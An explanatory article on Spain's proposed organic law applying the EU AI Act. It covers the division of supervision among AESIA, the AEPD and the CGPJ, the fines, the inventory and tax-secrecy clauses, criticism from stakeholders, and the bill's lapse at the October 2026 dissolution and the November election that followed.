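# Spain's AI governance bill: how it was received and what happened to it in parliament

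## What would the bill do, and how did it change before reaching Congress?

The bill on the good use and governance of artificial intelligence is Spain's proposed law for applying the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation governing AI in all its member states. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, presented a first draft on 11 March 2025, and the government approved a revised text for Congress, the lower house of parliament, on 26 May 2026. The bill adds very little to what the AI Act already requires of private companies. It mainly sets out who in Spain would enforce the AI Act and what would happen to those who break it. One chapter, purely Spanish in origin, covers the central government's own use of AI.

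The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or inferring employees' emotions at work. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, rates borrowers or helps a judge interpret the law. Chatbots and synthetic images are subject to lighter transparency duties. Most of these duties fall on the provider, who supplies a system, or the deployer, the person or body that uses it under its own authority.

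### Why a directly applicable regulation needs a Spanish statute

As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies in every member state without needing a national law, but it leaves some tasks to each state. A background dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), lists these tasks. Each state must designate at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems and can sanction breaches, and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify AI systems. It must also set the procedure for penalties, arrange inspections and open at least one test environment, alone or with other states.

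The fines in the bill require a statute. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública cited Law 40/2015 when it announced the bill in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). Under that law, the administration can punish only where a statute defines the offence, the penalty and the procedure. In March 2025 the ministry had expected fines for banned practices to begin on 2 August 2025, under the rules in the draft, but the draft was still in preparation when that date passed. By the government's reasoning, the AI Act's bans therefore applied in Spain while no Spanish authority could fine anyone under the Act for breaking them.

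The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the large models that many other products run on, so the bill leaves breaches involving these models to the Commission.

### Who would supervise what

The government chose to spread supervision over many bodies. The preamble to the bill, which the Congreso de los Diputados published as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), gives expertise as the main reason. The AI Act also limits the government's options, because it leaves AI inside regulated products to the existing product regulators and requires special guarantees of independence for the bodies that supervise AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. Article 5 of the bill divides supervision as follows.

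| Authority | Main systems under its supervision |
|---|---|
| AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence | Banned manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or school; high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services; transparency duties; whatever the bill assigns to nobody else |
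| AEPD, the Spanish Data Protection Agency, with its regional counterparts | Banned scraping of faces and biometric sorting by sensitive traits; most high-risk biometric identification; migration, asylum and border control |
| CGPJ, the General Council of the Judiciary | Banned crime prediction from personal profiles and banned real-time biometric identification by police; high-risk systems for police and courts |
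| Bank of Spain and CNMV, the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms that each already supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product regulators | AI in machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and similar goods |

Surprisingly, the bill would have the CGPJ, the governing body of Spain's judges, inspect the software of police forces. The independence requirement explains much of this choice, since AESIA is attached to the digital ministry and is therefore a poor candidate to supervise the state's own coercive powers. To address this, the bill would give the government six months from the law's entry into force to start legislation that would protect AESIA from outside instructions and give its directors fixed terms and limited grounds for dismissal. The bill sets no deadline for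 completing that legislation.

AESIA would also act as Spain's single point of contact with the EU. It would run a single channel for public complaints and pass each one to the competent authority within ten working days. Anyone could complain, but doing so would not make them a party to the penalty proceedings. If a product regulator reported that it lacked the staff or money to supervise AI, AESIA would take over that supervision until the regulator could do so itself.

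La Moncloa's slides on the bill, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, present AESIA as the system's referee, which overstates its authority. AESIA would chair a joint committee of supervisors, but the committee's decisions would not bind the CGPJ or independent administrative authorities such as the AEPD. A supervisor whose decision touched another's field would have to ask that supervisor for a report before deciding.

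### Test environments, the inventory and the AI delegate

A test environment, or "sandbox", lets a company try out an AI system under official guidance before selling it. AESIA would run the sandbox that the AI Act requires. Other supervisors could open sandboxes in their own fields if they showed that they had the resources. Nobody else could open one because, according to the preamble, companies join a sandbox for legal certainty, and advice is more useful when it follows the criteria of the authority that will later inspect them. Spain already had a pilot, for which the government invited applications in December 2024. Up to 12 high-risk systems could take part for a year. The bill would repeal the 2023 decree behind that pilot and start again under the AI Act's rules.

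Article 12 provides for an inventory of the AI systems, high-risk or not, used in the state public sector's electronic administrative procedures. It does not cover regional or local government. Each entry must give at least the system's provider, deployer and category. A later decree would specify who keeps the inventory and what else it must include.

The exceptions are wide, covering defence and national security, critical infrastructure, systems still being tested, and anything connected with the cybersecurity of state systems. They also cover tools against benefit fraud and any system whose disclosure would conflict with the limits that Spain's transparency law already sets on access to information. An official who wanted to keep a system off the list would often find a ground for doing so. How much the public learned would depend on the decree and on how strictly claims to an exception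 were checked.

Every body in the state public sector would also appoint an AI delegate, either a career civil servant or a permanent employee, with technical and legal knowledge of AI. The delegate would develop internal policy and advise on assessments of discriminatory bias and of effects on fundamental rights. La Moncloa's slides also list staff training, procurement advice and help launching new AI projects among the delegate's tasks. The last task fits a little awkwardly with the others, because the person promoting a ministry's AI projects would also advise on whether they are lawful.

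### Offences and fines

The bill classifies offences as very serious, serious or minor. Its maximum fines differ from the ranges that the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública gave for the draft in *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025). Percentages are of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

| Offence | Draft, March 2025 | Bill, May 2026 |
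|---|---|---|
| Very serious: banned practices | €7.5m to €35m, or 2% to 7% | up to €35m or 7% |
| Very serious: failure to report a serious incident | €7.5m to €15m, or 2% to 3% | up to €15m or 3% |
| Serious | €500,000 to €7.5m, or 1% to 2% | up to €7.5m or 1% |
| Minor | no figure in the ministry's announcement | up to €500,000 or 0.5% |

The maximum for a company is the higher of the two figures. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the authority may use the lower one.

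Most breaches of the duties on high-risk systems would count as serious, such as selling a system that fails the technical requirements, running one without competent human oversight, or skipping the assessment of fundamental rights. Minor offences would include giving an authority incomplete answers or leaving contact details off the packaging. The authority could close a minor case with an unpublished warning once the offender had admitted responsibility and put things right. Offenders could cut a fine by 25% by admitting the breach and by another 25% by paying early, provided they gave up any administrative appeal. The authority could also order a system to be withdrawn or disconnected for a banned practice, or for an offence in which the system had caused a serious incident.

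The revision made the penalties milder. It removed the minimum fines and cut the ceiling for serious offences from 2% to 1% of turnover. Disobeying a supervisor's orders, which the ministry had listed as very serious in 2025, became a serious offence. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches of operators' duties, whereas the bill caps fines for these breaches at €7.5 million or 1%. The preamble describes the ceilings as fitting the AI Act's thresholds and gives no reason for the lower figures. La Moncloa's slides still showed €15 million or 3% for high-risk systems, but in the bill only failure to report a serious incident carries that ceiling.

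### The labelling rules, and one deepfake published twice

Articles 17 and 21 of the bill penalise breaches of the duties in article 50 of the AI Act as serious offences. Article 17 covers providers, who must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that its artificial origin is detectable. Article 21 covers deployers, who must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Deployers must also disclose that deepfakes are artificial, and do the same for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The AI Act requires the disclosure to be clear and to come no later than the first exposure.

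Article 17.1(b), on marking synthetic content, appears to contain a copying error. It cites paragraphs 1 and 5 of the AI Act's article 50, but the marking duty is in paragraph 2. Paragraph 1 contains the chatbot duty, which article 17.1(a) already covers with the same citation. This could matter because statutes in Spain are expected to define each offence precisely. A provider facing a fine could argue that the cited provision imposes no duty to mark anything. The authority would reply, plausibly, that the article describes the conduct in plain words. An amendment replacing the reference to paragraph 1 with one to paragraph 2 would avoid the dispute.

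Suppose a company publishes a realistic, unlabelled AI-generated video of a rival's chief executive confessing to fraud. The company is the deployer, article 21.1(b) applies, and the case goes to AESIA. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €20 million, while one with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €7.5 million, since 1% of its turnover is only €3 million. For a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum could be the lower figure, €200,000.

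A ministry that published the same video would commit the same offence, and AESIA would again handle the case, but article 39 rules out a fine. AESIA would declare the infringement, warn the ministry and order it to end the infringement or repair its effects, for example by adding the label or taking the video down. It could also inform the office in charge of personnel, which might open disciplinary proceedings against the officials involved. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine public bodies, and Spain's government chose not to fine them. Until its promised reform, AESIA would issue these warnings to other ministries while attached to one itself.

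### From the draft to the bill

The government approved the draft on 11 March 2025 under the urgent procedure, which shortens the deadlines for preparing a bill. ESMARTCITY (2025), a Spanish trade news site, reported that the public hearing would stay open until 26 March. According to the preamble, citizens, businesses, civil organisations, the judicial sector and academics submitted comments, and officials met industry associations and public bodies. After the advisory opinions, the Council of Ministers approved the final text on 26 May 2026.

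Neither of the ministry's announcements explains why an urgent text took fourteen months. Gathering opinions took up part of that time. The AEPD's report has a 2026 reference number, so consultation was still going on at least nine months after the hearing closed. The EU was also renegotiating parts of the AI Act in the spring of 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May, less than three weeks before the government approved the bill. Ministers may have been waiting for that deal, but this is a guess based on the dates.

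The clearest effect of the hearing was the addition of a chapter on the state public sector. ESMARTCITY's list of the draft's chapters does not include one, and the ministry attributed the addition to numerous proposals from the hearing. The draft also had a chapter on prohibitions and exceptions, with an annex of cases in which the police could obtain authorisation to use biometric data to identify people in public places in real time. The bill has no such annex. It punishes real-time identification without authorisation, or beyond the limits of an authorisation, but contains no Spanish rules on when to grant authorisation.

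The role of the Consejo General del Poder Judicial (CGPJ) grew between the draft and the bill. According to its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the CGPJ asked for supervisory powers on 31 October 2024, before the draft existed, to protect judicial independence. The draft gave these powers to the CGPJ's data protection directorate, for high-risk systems in the courts and biometrics used in the administration of justice. The bill names the CGPJ itself as supervisor and adds law enforcement to its remit.

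Under the draft, the Central Electoral Board, the independent body that oversees Spanish elections, would have supervised AI systems that could influence voters. The bill amends the electoral law to give this task to AESIA instead. The amendment would take effect only together with the reform of AESIA's status, which suggests that the government saw a problem with letting a ministry's agency supervise campaign technology.

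The bill also changed from a proposed ordinary law to a proposed organic law, the type that Spain's Constitution reserves for fundamental rights and certain other matters and that needs an absolute majority in Congress. The change came late, since the AEPD's report still described the text as an ordinary law. Only three provisions have organic rank: the offences on real-time biometric identification, the offence of searching for a suspect in recorded material without authorisation, and the amendment on elections. The elections amendment alone would have required an organic law, because it changes the electoral law, which only another organic law can amend.

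An opinion from the Council of State, the government's highest advisory body, may have had a similar influence. The evidence is indirect and comes from *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026), a set of amendments proposed by AEDAF, Spain's association of tax advisers. AEDAF cites the Council as saying that restrictions on the core of a fundamental right require an organic law. The association was lobbying against one clause and chose quotations that supported its case.

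That clause would amend the General Tax Law to keep algorithms and AI systems used against tax fraud secret, to the extent that knowing about them could weaken enforcement or help people evade tax. The tax administration could not disclose them to taxpayers or to "bodies outside the application of taxes", a phrase that AEDAF fears could cover judges and supervisors. AEDAF reads the government's impact memorandum as showing that the clause was added after all the advisory bodies had reported.

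If so, none of them assessed it, but AEDAF's extracts show what some of them thought about secret algorithms in general. The State Legal Service, the government's lawyers, had suggested regulating AI in tax matters to give it legal cover, guarantees and limits. It also cited a Supreme Court judgment on BOSCO, the program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills, and concluded from it that limits on algorithmic transparency require weighing the interests in each case. The CGPJ warned that people who cannot learn how a system works will struggle to challenge its results in court, and called judicial control of such systems "structural".

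The final text only partly meets these concerns. It gives the tax administration the legal cover, and it makes secrecy depend on the risk to enforcement while still allowing general information to be published. But it does not require anyone to weigh that risk against the taxpayer's interests in a particular case. Beyond the inventory, it adds no right to learn how a public algorithm reached its result.

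## What did companies, rights groups and legal scholars say about it?

There is little public record of these reactions. ESMARTCITY (2025) reported that comments on the draft went to the digital ministry by email in March 2025. The bill's preamble doesn't name the participants or describe their arguments, so it doesn't show which companies objected to the fines or whether any rights group defended them.

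The most detailed criticism comes from the AEPD, Spain's data protection agency. Its legal service issued a formal report on a revised draft of 37 articles, written between the March 2025 draft and the 41-article bill. Lorenzo Cotino, the professor of constitutional law who heads the agency, criticised the bill itself in June 2026. AEDAF, the tax advisers' association, also criticised the bill, but its objection was to the secrecy of tax algorithms.

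### Do the fines and the number of supervisors burden small firms?

The government's answer, given in the bill's preamble, is that the bill requires nothing of companies beyond what the AI Act already does. This is broadly correct, since nearly every offence refers back to a duty in the AI Act.

A small firm could still object to how the bill caps its fines. Under the AI Act, the maximum for a small or medium-sized firm is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. Under article 30.8 of the bill, the authority "may" use the lower figure. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million that commits a serious offence, the lower figure is €20,000 and the higher one is €7.5 million. The start-up would probably win in court, because EU law prevails and article 30.8 itself cites the European rule. But it should not need to go to court, and changing "may" to "must" would settle the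 matter. The background dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados adds that authorities have to consider a small firm's size and means when they set a fine, though neither excuses the breach.

The number of supervisors is harder to fix. A small company that makes software for recognising emotions from faces would answer to AESIA if it sold the software to a shop, to the AEPD if it sold it to border guards, and to the CGPJ if it sold it to a police force. The supervisors would consult each other and meet in a joint committee, but the committee could not bind the AEPD or the CGPJ, so the company could face three interpretations of the same rules. The AEPD would defend this arrangement as necessary for its independence. In its report on the revised draft, it welcomed the clause that freed it from the committee's decisions and asked for a similar exemption from AESIA's other coordinating measures.

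The bill also allows penalty proceedings to take 18 months in serious or very serious cases, which is a long time for a start-up with one product.

Óscar López, the digital minister, rejects the idea that regulation and innovation compete. In March 2025 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública presented the draft as combining both, and La Moncloa's slides on the bill describe Spanish AI as innovative and compatible with regulation. In September 2026, while the bill was in Congress, López said there was no need to fear innovation and Spain was "very well positioned" on regulation, according to El Plural's *Óscar López pone límites a la IA pero pide no tenerle miedo* (2026).

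The best evidence for López's view is the test environment, or sandbox. Under the AI Act, authorities cannot fine a firm for infringing the Act if it follows the sandbox's guidance in good faith. For a small company, that protection could be worth more than any discount on a fine. But the AI Act already requires Spain to offer at least one sandbox, and the bill's single article on the subject provides no funding and sets no minimum number of places. If the new sandbox were as small as the pilot, which had room for 12 systems, very few firms would benefit.

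### Should public bodies escape fines?

Article 39 of the bill exempts public bodies from fines. The usual argument for such a rule is that fining a ministry only moves public money from one account to another, while fining a hospital takes money from patient care. Spain's data protection law already has the same exemption for public administrations. The government does not develop this argument and notes only, in the preamble, that the rule is in line with the AI Act.

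Public administrations use AI in decisions that can directly affect people's rights, and the AI Act imposes heavier duties on some of these uses, as the dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados points out. This is one argument against giving public administrations the weakest penalty. Another is that people have less choice about dealing with them. Someone claiming unemployment benefit has nowhere else to go, while a customer who distrusts a bank's software can try another bank.

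The details of the bill weaken the penalty for public bodies further. A private offender who ignores an order can face repeated coercive fines, each up to 10% of the original fine, but a public body has no original fine from which to calculate the 10%. The supervisor could record that the body had ignored earlier orders and could impose stricter corrective measures. AESIA would have to publish all "sanctions", but the bill doesn't make clear whether a warning to a ministry counts as one.

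Article 39 also fails to define the public bodies it covers. Elsewhere the bill takes its definition of the "state public sector" from the General Budget Law, which includes state-owned companies. If that definition applied to Article 39, Correos, the state postal company, would receive a warning for screening job applicants with an unlawful system, while a private courier could pay €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover for the same offence. Limiting the exemption to bodies that exercise public authority would remove this advantage and keep the rest of the government's policy.

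### Is AESIA independent enough?

AESIA already has a degree of autonomy. The preamble to its statute (BOE, 2023) describes it as a state agency with its own legal personality, assets and management. The government can also point out that the bill assigns oversight of AI in policing, courts and border control to other supervisors and promises to reform AESIA.

That reform would change less than it appears to, because AESIA already has the separate legal personality, assets of its own and autonomous management that the bill provides for. The guarantees AESIA lacks would have to come from another law, which the preamble wrongly implies would be finished within six months. The bill also does not provide for AESIA to become an independent administrative authority, the legal status that the AEPD has. The bill cites article 84 of Law 40/2015, which lists several kinds of public body, including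 ordinary state agencies.

Until the reform, AESIA would be attached to a ministry that promotes AI while supervising AI used to decide who receives public benefits. La Moncloa's slides advertise more than €1.5 billion for deploying the technology and a public Spanish-language AI, ALIA. The same ministry would also contain the notifying authority for most high-risk systems, and would propose which body supervises any practice the EU bans in future. The agency would have little protection if a minister pressured it, though none of this proves that it would favour the government.

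The AEPD's report on the revised draft also discussed independence, but its main concern was AESIA's influence over other supervisors, especially those that the law already protects from government instructions. The bill met many of the AEPD's requests.

| What the AEPD sought in the revised draft | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| AESIA should not take measures itself after a serious incident in an independent authority's field | AESIA may propose, promote or coordinate measures |
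| Independent authorities should not report to AESIA every year on their staff and money | A report to the European Commission every two years, sent through AESIA |
| Independent authorities should not need an opinion from AESIA before opening a sandbox | No such opinion required |
| AESIA's technical assistance should not extend to independent authorities | Support in exercising official powers allowed if it does not affect their independence |
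| The ministry's notifying authority should not supervise or punish the AEPD when it certifies systems | Exemption granted |
| Money for the AEPD's new tasks | No funding provision |

The funding dispute in the last row may matter most. In its impact memorandum on the revised draft, the government estimated that the bill would add no cost to the budget, because AESIA already had staff who could help other supervisors with technical work. The AEPD replied that technical help would not cover complaints, public guidance, incident records or inspections, and that the AI Act requires each state to give its authorities adequate resources. After the first draft, it had estimated that it needed €3 million for a new AI department with 38 posts. It estimated that the revised draft would require another seven posts and €450,000. Some scepticism is reasonable because the agency was estimating its own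 budget, but zero is not a serious estimate for a body that would have to inspect biometric and border systems.

### Facial recognition and the role of the AEPD

Lorenzo Cotino of Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, told El HuffPost in an interview published on 11 June 2026 that Spain would not go as far as China or the United States, but that facial recognition was coming to its public spaces and "needs guarantees" (*Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD)*, 2026). He also worried that the bill did not rely enough on his agency. Four days later, El HuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported his concern again, under a headline urging society to be "vigilant".

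Under the AI Act, police may identify people in public in real time only if national law expressly allows it and sets out how to request, grant and supervise authorisations. The revised draft penalised misuse of this power but had no rules for granting it. In its formal report, the AEPD called this a blank reference and asked the government either to add the rules or to remove the offences until the rules existed.

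The government kept the offences in the bill but did not add the rules. A reasonable defence is that without national rules no police force can obtain a valid authorisation, so an offence of acting without one helps to enforce the ban. But the AEPD's objection holds for the offence of exceeding an authorisation's limits, because no valid authorisation can exist without those rules. The bill also lowers the classification of identification without authorisation from very serious in the revised draft to serious in article 21. Article 14 still treats banned practices as very serious, so the two articles overlap. For a police force the difference would be largely symbolic, because article 39 rules out a fine under either classification.

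Cotino's complaint about his agency's role is harder to reconcile with the formal report. The revised draft would have made the AEPD responsible for high-risk police systems, including crime prediction and real-time identification such as facial recognition. The AEPD's legal service asked the government to reconsider this role, arguing that the CGPJ and the public prosecutor's office already supervise data used for judicial purposes. The bill then gave responsibility for these systems to the CGPJ.

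The agency's reasoning was stronger for courts than for police, since much police work never reaches a judge. Cotino may have wanted a right to be consulted rather than the whole task, but that is a guess. Under the bill, the CGPJ would have to request the AEPD's opinion on any decision that could affect the AEPD's powers, and the AEPD would have ten working days to give it. The bill would not oblige the CGPJ to follow that opinion.

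### Do the inventory's exceptions and the tax secrecy clause defeat its purpose?

The government presents the inventory as a guarantee that the state will use AI well. It also has a sound reason for some secrecy. For example, if fraudsters learn the amount above which a tax office's software flags cash payments, they will keep their payments just below it.

Even without exceptions, the public might learn little from the inventory, because the bill does not require entries to include each system's purpose. In its report on the revised draft, the AEPD proposed adding the information that providers of high-risk systems must enter in the EU's database, including the system's purpose and a basic description of the data it uses and how it works. The AEPD also wanted the law to name the body in charge of the inventory and to describe the AI delegate's functions and independence. The bill leaves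 most of this to a later decree and does not guarantee the delegate's independence.

Some exceptions require more justification from officials than others. The fraud detection exception requires them to show that the circumstances justify it, but it is unclear whether this applies to every fraud system or only to those that publicity would expose to attack. The exception based on the transparency law could be fairly narrow, since that law requires officials to weigh the public interest before withholding information. But the bill applies the exception wherever publication "may" come up against one of the law's limits, which encourages officials to skip that step. The cybersecurity exception covers anything connected with cybersecurity, even indirectly.

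Under a separate rule, the inventory may include tax systems but not any information that would let someone infer how they select taxpayers. AEDAF believes the government added the accompanying secrecy clause for the General Tax Law late, and the report by the data protection agency (AEPD) supports this view. The report lists the revised draft's additional and final provisions, none of which amends tax law. The agency therefore reported on a text without the clause, even though the clause restricts what people can learn about automated decisions that concern them.

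Secrecy can be justified for selection rules that a fraudster could exploit. It is much harder to justify withholding a system's purpose or refusing to show a court how the system treated a particular taxpayer. The bill could have protected the selection rules without casting doubt on whether the purpose must be disclosed or whether a court can examine a taxpayer's case.

### Should people who complain become parties to the case?

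Under article 9.3 of the bill, submitting a complaint would not make someone a party to the administrative proceedings, with a party's rights to see the file, offer evidence and appeal. In the preamble, the government argues that complaints help supervisors detect risks and that the rule matches general administrative procedure. It has a point, because anyone may complain under the bill, including a competitor or someone who has never encountered the system, and a supervisor could hardly run a case with thousands of parties.

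The rule denies party status only to people whose sole claim to it is that they complained. It does not expressly exclude someone whose own rights are at stake, and Article 39 requires the supervisor to notify affected people who have party status when it warns a public body. A job applicant rejected by an unlawful system could therefore ask to join the case as an affected person, though she would have to persuade the supervisor, and perhaps a court, that the outcome concerned her directly.

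The stronger objection is that everyone else may never get an answer. Once AESIA has forwarded a complaint, the bill sets no deadline for the competent supervisor to examine it. The supervisor must give reasons for closing a complaint, but article 9 does not require it to send them to the complainant. EU data protection law, by contrast, requires authorities to inform complainants of progress and the outcome. The AEPD would apply both laws, so someone who complained to it about a face-scanning system could have a right to an answer under data protection law but no clear right to one under the AI bill. The government could add a duty to reply without removing article 9.3.

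Employees who report their own company would have better protection. Article 10 extends Spain's whistleblower law to them, including its safeguards against retaliation.

### Are the labelling offences clear enough to punish?

The revised draft assigned AESIA to supervise systems that might breach "the duty of transparency". The AEPD objected that the AI Act contains several transparency duties, and asked the government to specify whether it meant those in article 50, which cover chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content. The bill now cites article 50, so a company can tell which supervisor is responsible.

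In the preamble, the drafters promise "precise" cross-references, but the offence in article 17.1(b) cites the wrong paragraph for the duty to mark synthetic content. Article 31 refers to article 39 for the rules on companies that succeed an offender, but those rules are in article 41. These mistakes suggest that the drafters renumbered the text without checking every reference.

A provider could use the error in article 17 to contest a penalty in court, although the same sentence describes the duty in plain words. Article 21.1(b), which sets out the deployer's offence, cites the right paragraph and describes the conduct, so the authority could punish a deployer for an unlabelled deepfake even if the case against the software's provider failed.

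## How did the parties respond, and what happened in Congress?

A parliamentary committee could easily have corrected those drafting mistakes, but it ran out of time. The bill reached committee on 8 June 2026 and lapsed when parliament was dissolved on 6 October. Congress never held a final vote on it, so no party had to take a position on the whole text.

### The parties and the PP's videos

The draft law became a party-political issue on 11 March 2025, the day López presented it. A few days earlier, to mark International Women's Day, the conservative Partido Popular (PP), then the main opposition party, had published an AI-generated video. It showed fake versions of Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, and José Luis Ábalos, his former transport minister, with a catalogue of women. At his press conference López called deepfakes a topical issue and said that anyone could be impersonated.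 He also said that AI could help research Alzheimer's disease but could also spread hoaxes and attack democracy. The news site Crónica Económica took this as a clear reference to the PP's videos, although the remarks it quotes don't name the party. Its report includes no reply from the PP.

The video could not have led to a fine at the time, because the AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes only took effect in August 2026. Even now, obvious satire needs only a discreet disclosure. But the PP had grounds for concern about the draft. As a political party, it is not a public body, so it would probably have faced the same fines as a company, starting at €500,000 for an unlabelled deepfake. AESIA, the likely supervisor, was also attached to López's ministry.

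The PP did not object to applying the AI Act as such. Two months before the draft, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales* (2025) recorded that the economy committee had approved a PP motion calling for procedures to evaluate AI systems in line with the new European regulation. The PP had no majority on the committee, so at least one other group must have voted for the motion or abstained. Such motions do not bind the government, and this one came too early to address the bill's fines or its choice of supervisors.

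Sumar, the left-wing alliance that governed with the Socialists (PSOE), shared responsibility for the bill. It is unclear how the far-right Vox, the left-wing Podemos, or the Catalan and Basque parties Junts, ERC, PNV and EH Bildu would have voted. A few of their votes would have decided the outcome.

### Four months in committee

The Mesa, the board that runs Congress, sent the bill to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation on 8 June. Congress published the text on 12 June and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments. This was the ordinary period of 15 working days, although the government had prepared the draft under the urgent procedure.

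Deputies can amend a Spanish bill in two ways. A parliamentary group can file an amendment to the whole text, which asks Congress to send the bill back to the government or replace it with a complete alternative. The full chamber debates and votes on such amendments before the committee starts on the details. Groups and individual deputies can also propose changes to particular articles. Outside organisations cannot file amendments, so AEDAF, which drafted some in June against the tax secrecy clause, needed deputies to file them.

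It is unclear whether any group tried to have the whole bill rejected, or whether the Mesa extended the deadline. The background dossier that the Congreso de los Diputados prepared in August mentions no step after the referral, but it was meant to brief deputies on the subject, so it might not list every procedural decision.

Extending the AI bill's amendment deadline would have been normal. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) found that most of the proposals pending at the dissolution were blocked or abandoned in committee, with amendment periods that had run for months or years. In *Sentencia 32/2026, de 14 de abril de 2026* (2026), Spain's Tribunal Constitucional ruled on a complaint by 13 PP deputies about a different bill, whose amendment deadline the Mesa had extended 71 times in a row. The court held that the 71st extension violated the deputies' right to carry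 out their representative duties. The AI bill was far from that many extensions, since only 14 weeks separated its original deadline from the dissolution.

The calendar alone may explain much of the bill's lack of progress. Congress's ordinary sessions run from February to June and from September to December, so the amendment deadline fell on the last day before the summer break. That left about five weeks of ordinary session before Sánchez called the election, during which the committee would have had to report and the full chamber to vote. The Senate, where the PP had a majority, could then have taken up to two months. Even with broad support, the bill was very unlikely to become law by early October.

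### Could the bill have won 176 votes?

As an organic law, the bill needed the votes of 176 of the 350 deputies in a final vote on the whole text. Only three provisions, on biometrics and elections, had organic rank, but the vote would also have covered the rest of the bill, including AESIA's powers, the fines and the inventory. An abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against, unlike on an ordinary bill, which passes if more deputies vote for it than against it.

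The government could have lowered this hurdle by putting the three provisions in a short organic bill and the rest in an ordinary one. Because it kept everything in one bill, a dispute over police biometrics or election software could also have blocked the rules on chatbots.

The table adds up the seats that the most likely supporters won in July 2023. It shows Podemos separately because its deputies, elected on Sumar's lists, left the Sumar group that December.

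| Party | Seats | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| PSOE | 121 | 121 |
| Sumar, without Podemos | 27 | 148 |
| ERC | 7 | 155 |
| EH Bildu | 6 | 161 |
| PNV | 5 | 166 |
| BNG, a Galician nationalist party | 1 | 167 |
| Coalición Canaria, a Canarian regional party | 1 | 168 |
| Podemos | 4 | 172 |
| Junts | 7 | 179 |

Without votes from the right, the government needed both Junts and Podemos. With Junts but not Podemos, it would have had 175 votes, one too few. This assumes that every other deputy elected on these lists would have supported the bill, which was far from certain.

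With the PP's 137 votes, the government would not have needed any of these negotiations. A deal was conceivable, since the bill mostly carried out obligations that Spain already had under EU law, but the PP had little reason to give Sánchez a success so close to an election. Junts was no more dependable. On 2 October it joined the PP and Vox to defeat two government decrees on rental housing (González Senosiain, 2026, *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*). That vote showed how weak the government's majority had become, though not what Junts thought about AI.

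### The dissolution

Sánchez called the election three days after that defeat. The cabinet approved the dissolution on 5 October, and the official gazette published it the next day as Royal Decree 806/2026, according to LegalToday's *El BOE publica el Real Decreto de disolución de las Cortes* (2026).

Under article 207 of Congress's standing orders, a dissolution ends all pending business, including bills, except matters that the Constitution reserves for a standing committee of deputies, such as emergency decrees. Civio counted 89 government bills and 220 other legislative proposals pending at the dissolution. Congress can debate any of them again only if someone reintroduces it, and the whole procedure then starts again.

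González Senosiain, writing for AIthropology Lab, an online publication about AI and society, lists the AI governance bill among those that lapsed. He contrasts its fate with Prime Minister Sánchez's speeches. On 21 September, presenting a government AI plan called IA360, Sánchez said that AI was an immediate challenge, not one five or ten years away, and that Spain seemed to be responding a little late. On 1 October he compared letting the industry regulate itself to putting a fox in charge of a henhouse, and called for legal obligations and government supervision. Four days later, he made an election announcement of about 1,200 words that included only one sentence on AI.

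The election followed a defeat on housing, and many other government priorities fell along with the AI bill. *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (elDiario.es, 2026) lists among them the protection of minors on social networks and the cancellation of regional debt. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Sánchez did not care about the bill. But he was calling for legal obligations on AI, and he had given Congress less than four months to pass the law that would have enforced them.

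### The election of 29 November

The right won a clear majority. The seat totals below come from EcoAvant's *Resultado de las elecciones del 29N 2026 en mapas y gráficos* (2026), which used the almost complete count of 30 November.

| Party or bloc | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PP | 137 | 133 |
| PSOE | 121 | 116 |
| Vox | 33 | 52 |
| Sumar in 2023; its successor Frente Amplio and the Valencian party Compromís in 2026 | 31 | 13 |
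| Nationalist and pro-independence parties | 27 | 35 |
| UPN, a conservative party from Navarre | 1 | 1 |

The PP and Vox together have 185 seats, nine more than an absolute majority. *PP y Vox ponen fin a la era de Sánchez* (Rodríguez, 2026) gives the two parties 186, but that total appears to include UPN. Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the PP's leader, needs Vox's support to become prime minister. On election night, elDiario.es' *Resultados elecciones generales en España 2026* (2026) reported that the two parties would form a government.

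The PSOE can no longer pass its own bill. Even with the rest of the left and every nationalist party, it would have 164 votes. A PP–Vox government could pass an organic law alone if the two parties agreed on it. If Vox refused, the PP could turn to the PSOE, and together they would have 249 votes.

The PP's motion of January 2025 suggests that the party accepts the need for Spanish procedures under the AI Act, though it might want different supervisors or lower fines. Vox's intentions for this law are even less clear.

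### How could a new government revive the text?

The new chambers meet on 23 December, but Spanish law bars a caretaker government from sending bills to parliament. Feijóo, or another candidate, must first win the vote to become prime minister.

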